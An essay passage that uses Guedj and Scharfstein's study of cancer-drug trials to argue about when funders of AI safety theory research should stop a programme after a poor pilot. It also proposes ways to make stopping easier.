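Some drug companies also seem to find it hard to stop failing projects, though they have no voters either. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, which had products on the market or about to reach it, were developing 139 of them. The other 96 belonged to early-stage companies, which had revenues of no more than $30 million a year and often only one drug in trials. The table also divides the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash. The last column is calculated from the other two.

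| Type of company | Entered Phase 2 within two years | Of those, entered Phase 3 within three years | Share of all its drugs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 63 of 139 (45%) | 22 of 63 (35%) | 16% |
| Early-stage, less cash | 28 of 55 (51%) | 7 of 28 (25%) | 13% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 31 of 41 (76%) | 1 of 31 (3%) | 2% |

The early-stage companies with more cash took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase 2, but only one of the 31 went further. Tumours shrank in about 4% of patients in their Phase 2 trials, compared with 12% in the mature companies' trials.

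Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that Phase 2 succeeds, *X* the payoff if it does, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. The company should continue if *pX* − *I* is at least *A*. But managers of a company with one drug may lose their jobs, or the use of their specialised knowledge, if they stop. They continue if

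*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

where *b* is what continuing is worth to them personally. It can also stand for overconfidence. Managers with many drugs to choose from have less reason to favour any one of them.

After a bad reading in the noisy theory pilot, theory still has a 2.7% chance of success. That chance is worth £5.3 million and the programme costs £18 million, so only someone whose *b*, the extra value they place on carrying on, is at least £12.7 million would continue. People spending someone else's money can easily value carrying on that much.

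Guedj and Scharfstein found little support for the rival explanation that small companies pursue drugs that are less likely to succeed because those drugs would earn more if they did. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and the early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year against $99.7 million. The sales comparison includes only seven early-stage products.

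But reluctance to stop can't fully explain these results. A company that differed from the others only in continuing too often would still take its good drugs forward, so at least as large a share of all its drugs should reach Phase 3. The last column shows that a smaller share did at the early-stage companies with more cash, which probably had worse drugs to begin with or ran their trials less well. Companies with more cash may also differ in other ways, so the study doesn't prove that money caused the poor decisions.

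It still suggests that the person who decides whether to continue should have something else to spend the money on. A funder with several agendas is like a mature company, while an institute built around one theory is like an early-stage one. In the running example, the funder should therefore hold the £18 million until the pilot is over. Resolution is a mixed case. Most of its grant doesn't depend on scientific results, but it is pursuing several lines of work and can move money between them.

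Bringing in a partner may not be enough. Nearly two-thirds of the early-stage companies' drugs had an alliance, typically with a large company that helped pay for the trials, but the alliances made very little difference to how often the drugs went forward.

### Whether safety research is easier to stop than to start

People who work on AI safety have disagreed about how easy it is to stop a research programme. In an online forum, one writer argued that researchers should continue safety work even if they aren't sure of its value, because a programme is much easier to stop than to start. A reader replied that stopping is often harder, because work can be very difficult to end once people earn their living from it, especially if only specialists in it can judge whether it is any good.

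The two were partly talking about different things. A funder can stop a programme by not renewing its grant, while rebuilding a team of theorists may take years. The reply is about whether the funder will actually stop, and a programme's own staff are often the people best able to argue for continuing it.

The reply is strongest for foundational theory, where few outsiders can follow the work and results are often ambiguous. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that even clinical trials rarely succeed or fail outright, and that reasonable people can read the same results differently. So besides misleading the funder, a noisy pilot gives everyone who wants to continue a respectable argument for doing so. The earlier calculation left out this second harm.

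Alignment researchers do sometimes stop pursuing an approach that isn't working. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly announced that it had cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. That fits the drug evidence, because the team had other methods to turn to and its members kept their jobs. A nonprofit with one agenda and one funder would have found the same decision much harder.

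Before a pilot begins, a funder can make it easier to stop the work later. It can agree with the researchers on which results would justify the full programme, and ask someone with no stake in theoretical research to judge whether the pilot produced them. The Alignment Project can already end a grant if a team is unable to complete its work, but that doesn't cover a theory team that meets every milestone and shows that its idea is unpromising. The funder could also promise the researchers six months' pay to look for a new problem if the pilot goes badly. In the running example, that might add a few hundred thousand pounds to the cost of a failed pilot. The promise would be cheap if it made the team more willing to report a failure, since each unnecessary continuation costs £18 million.
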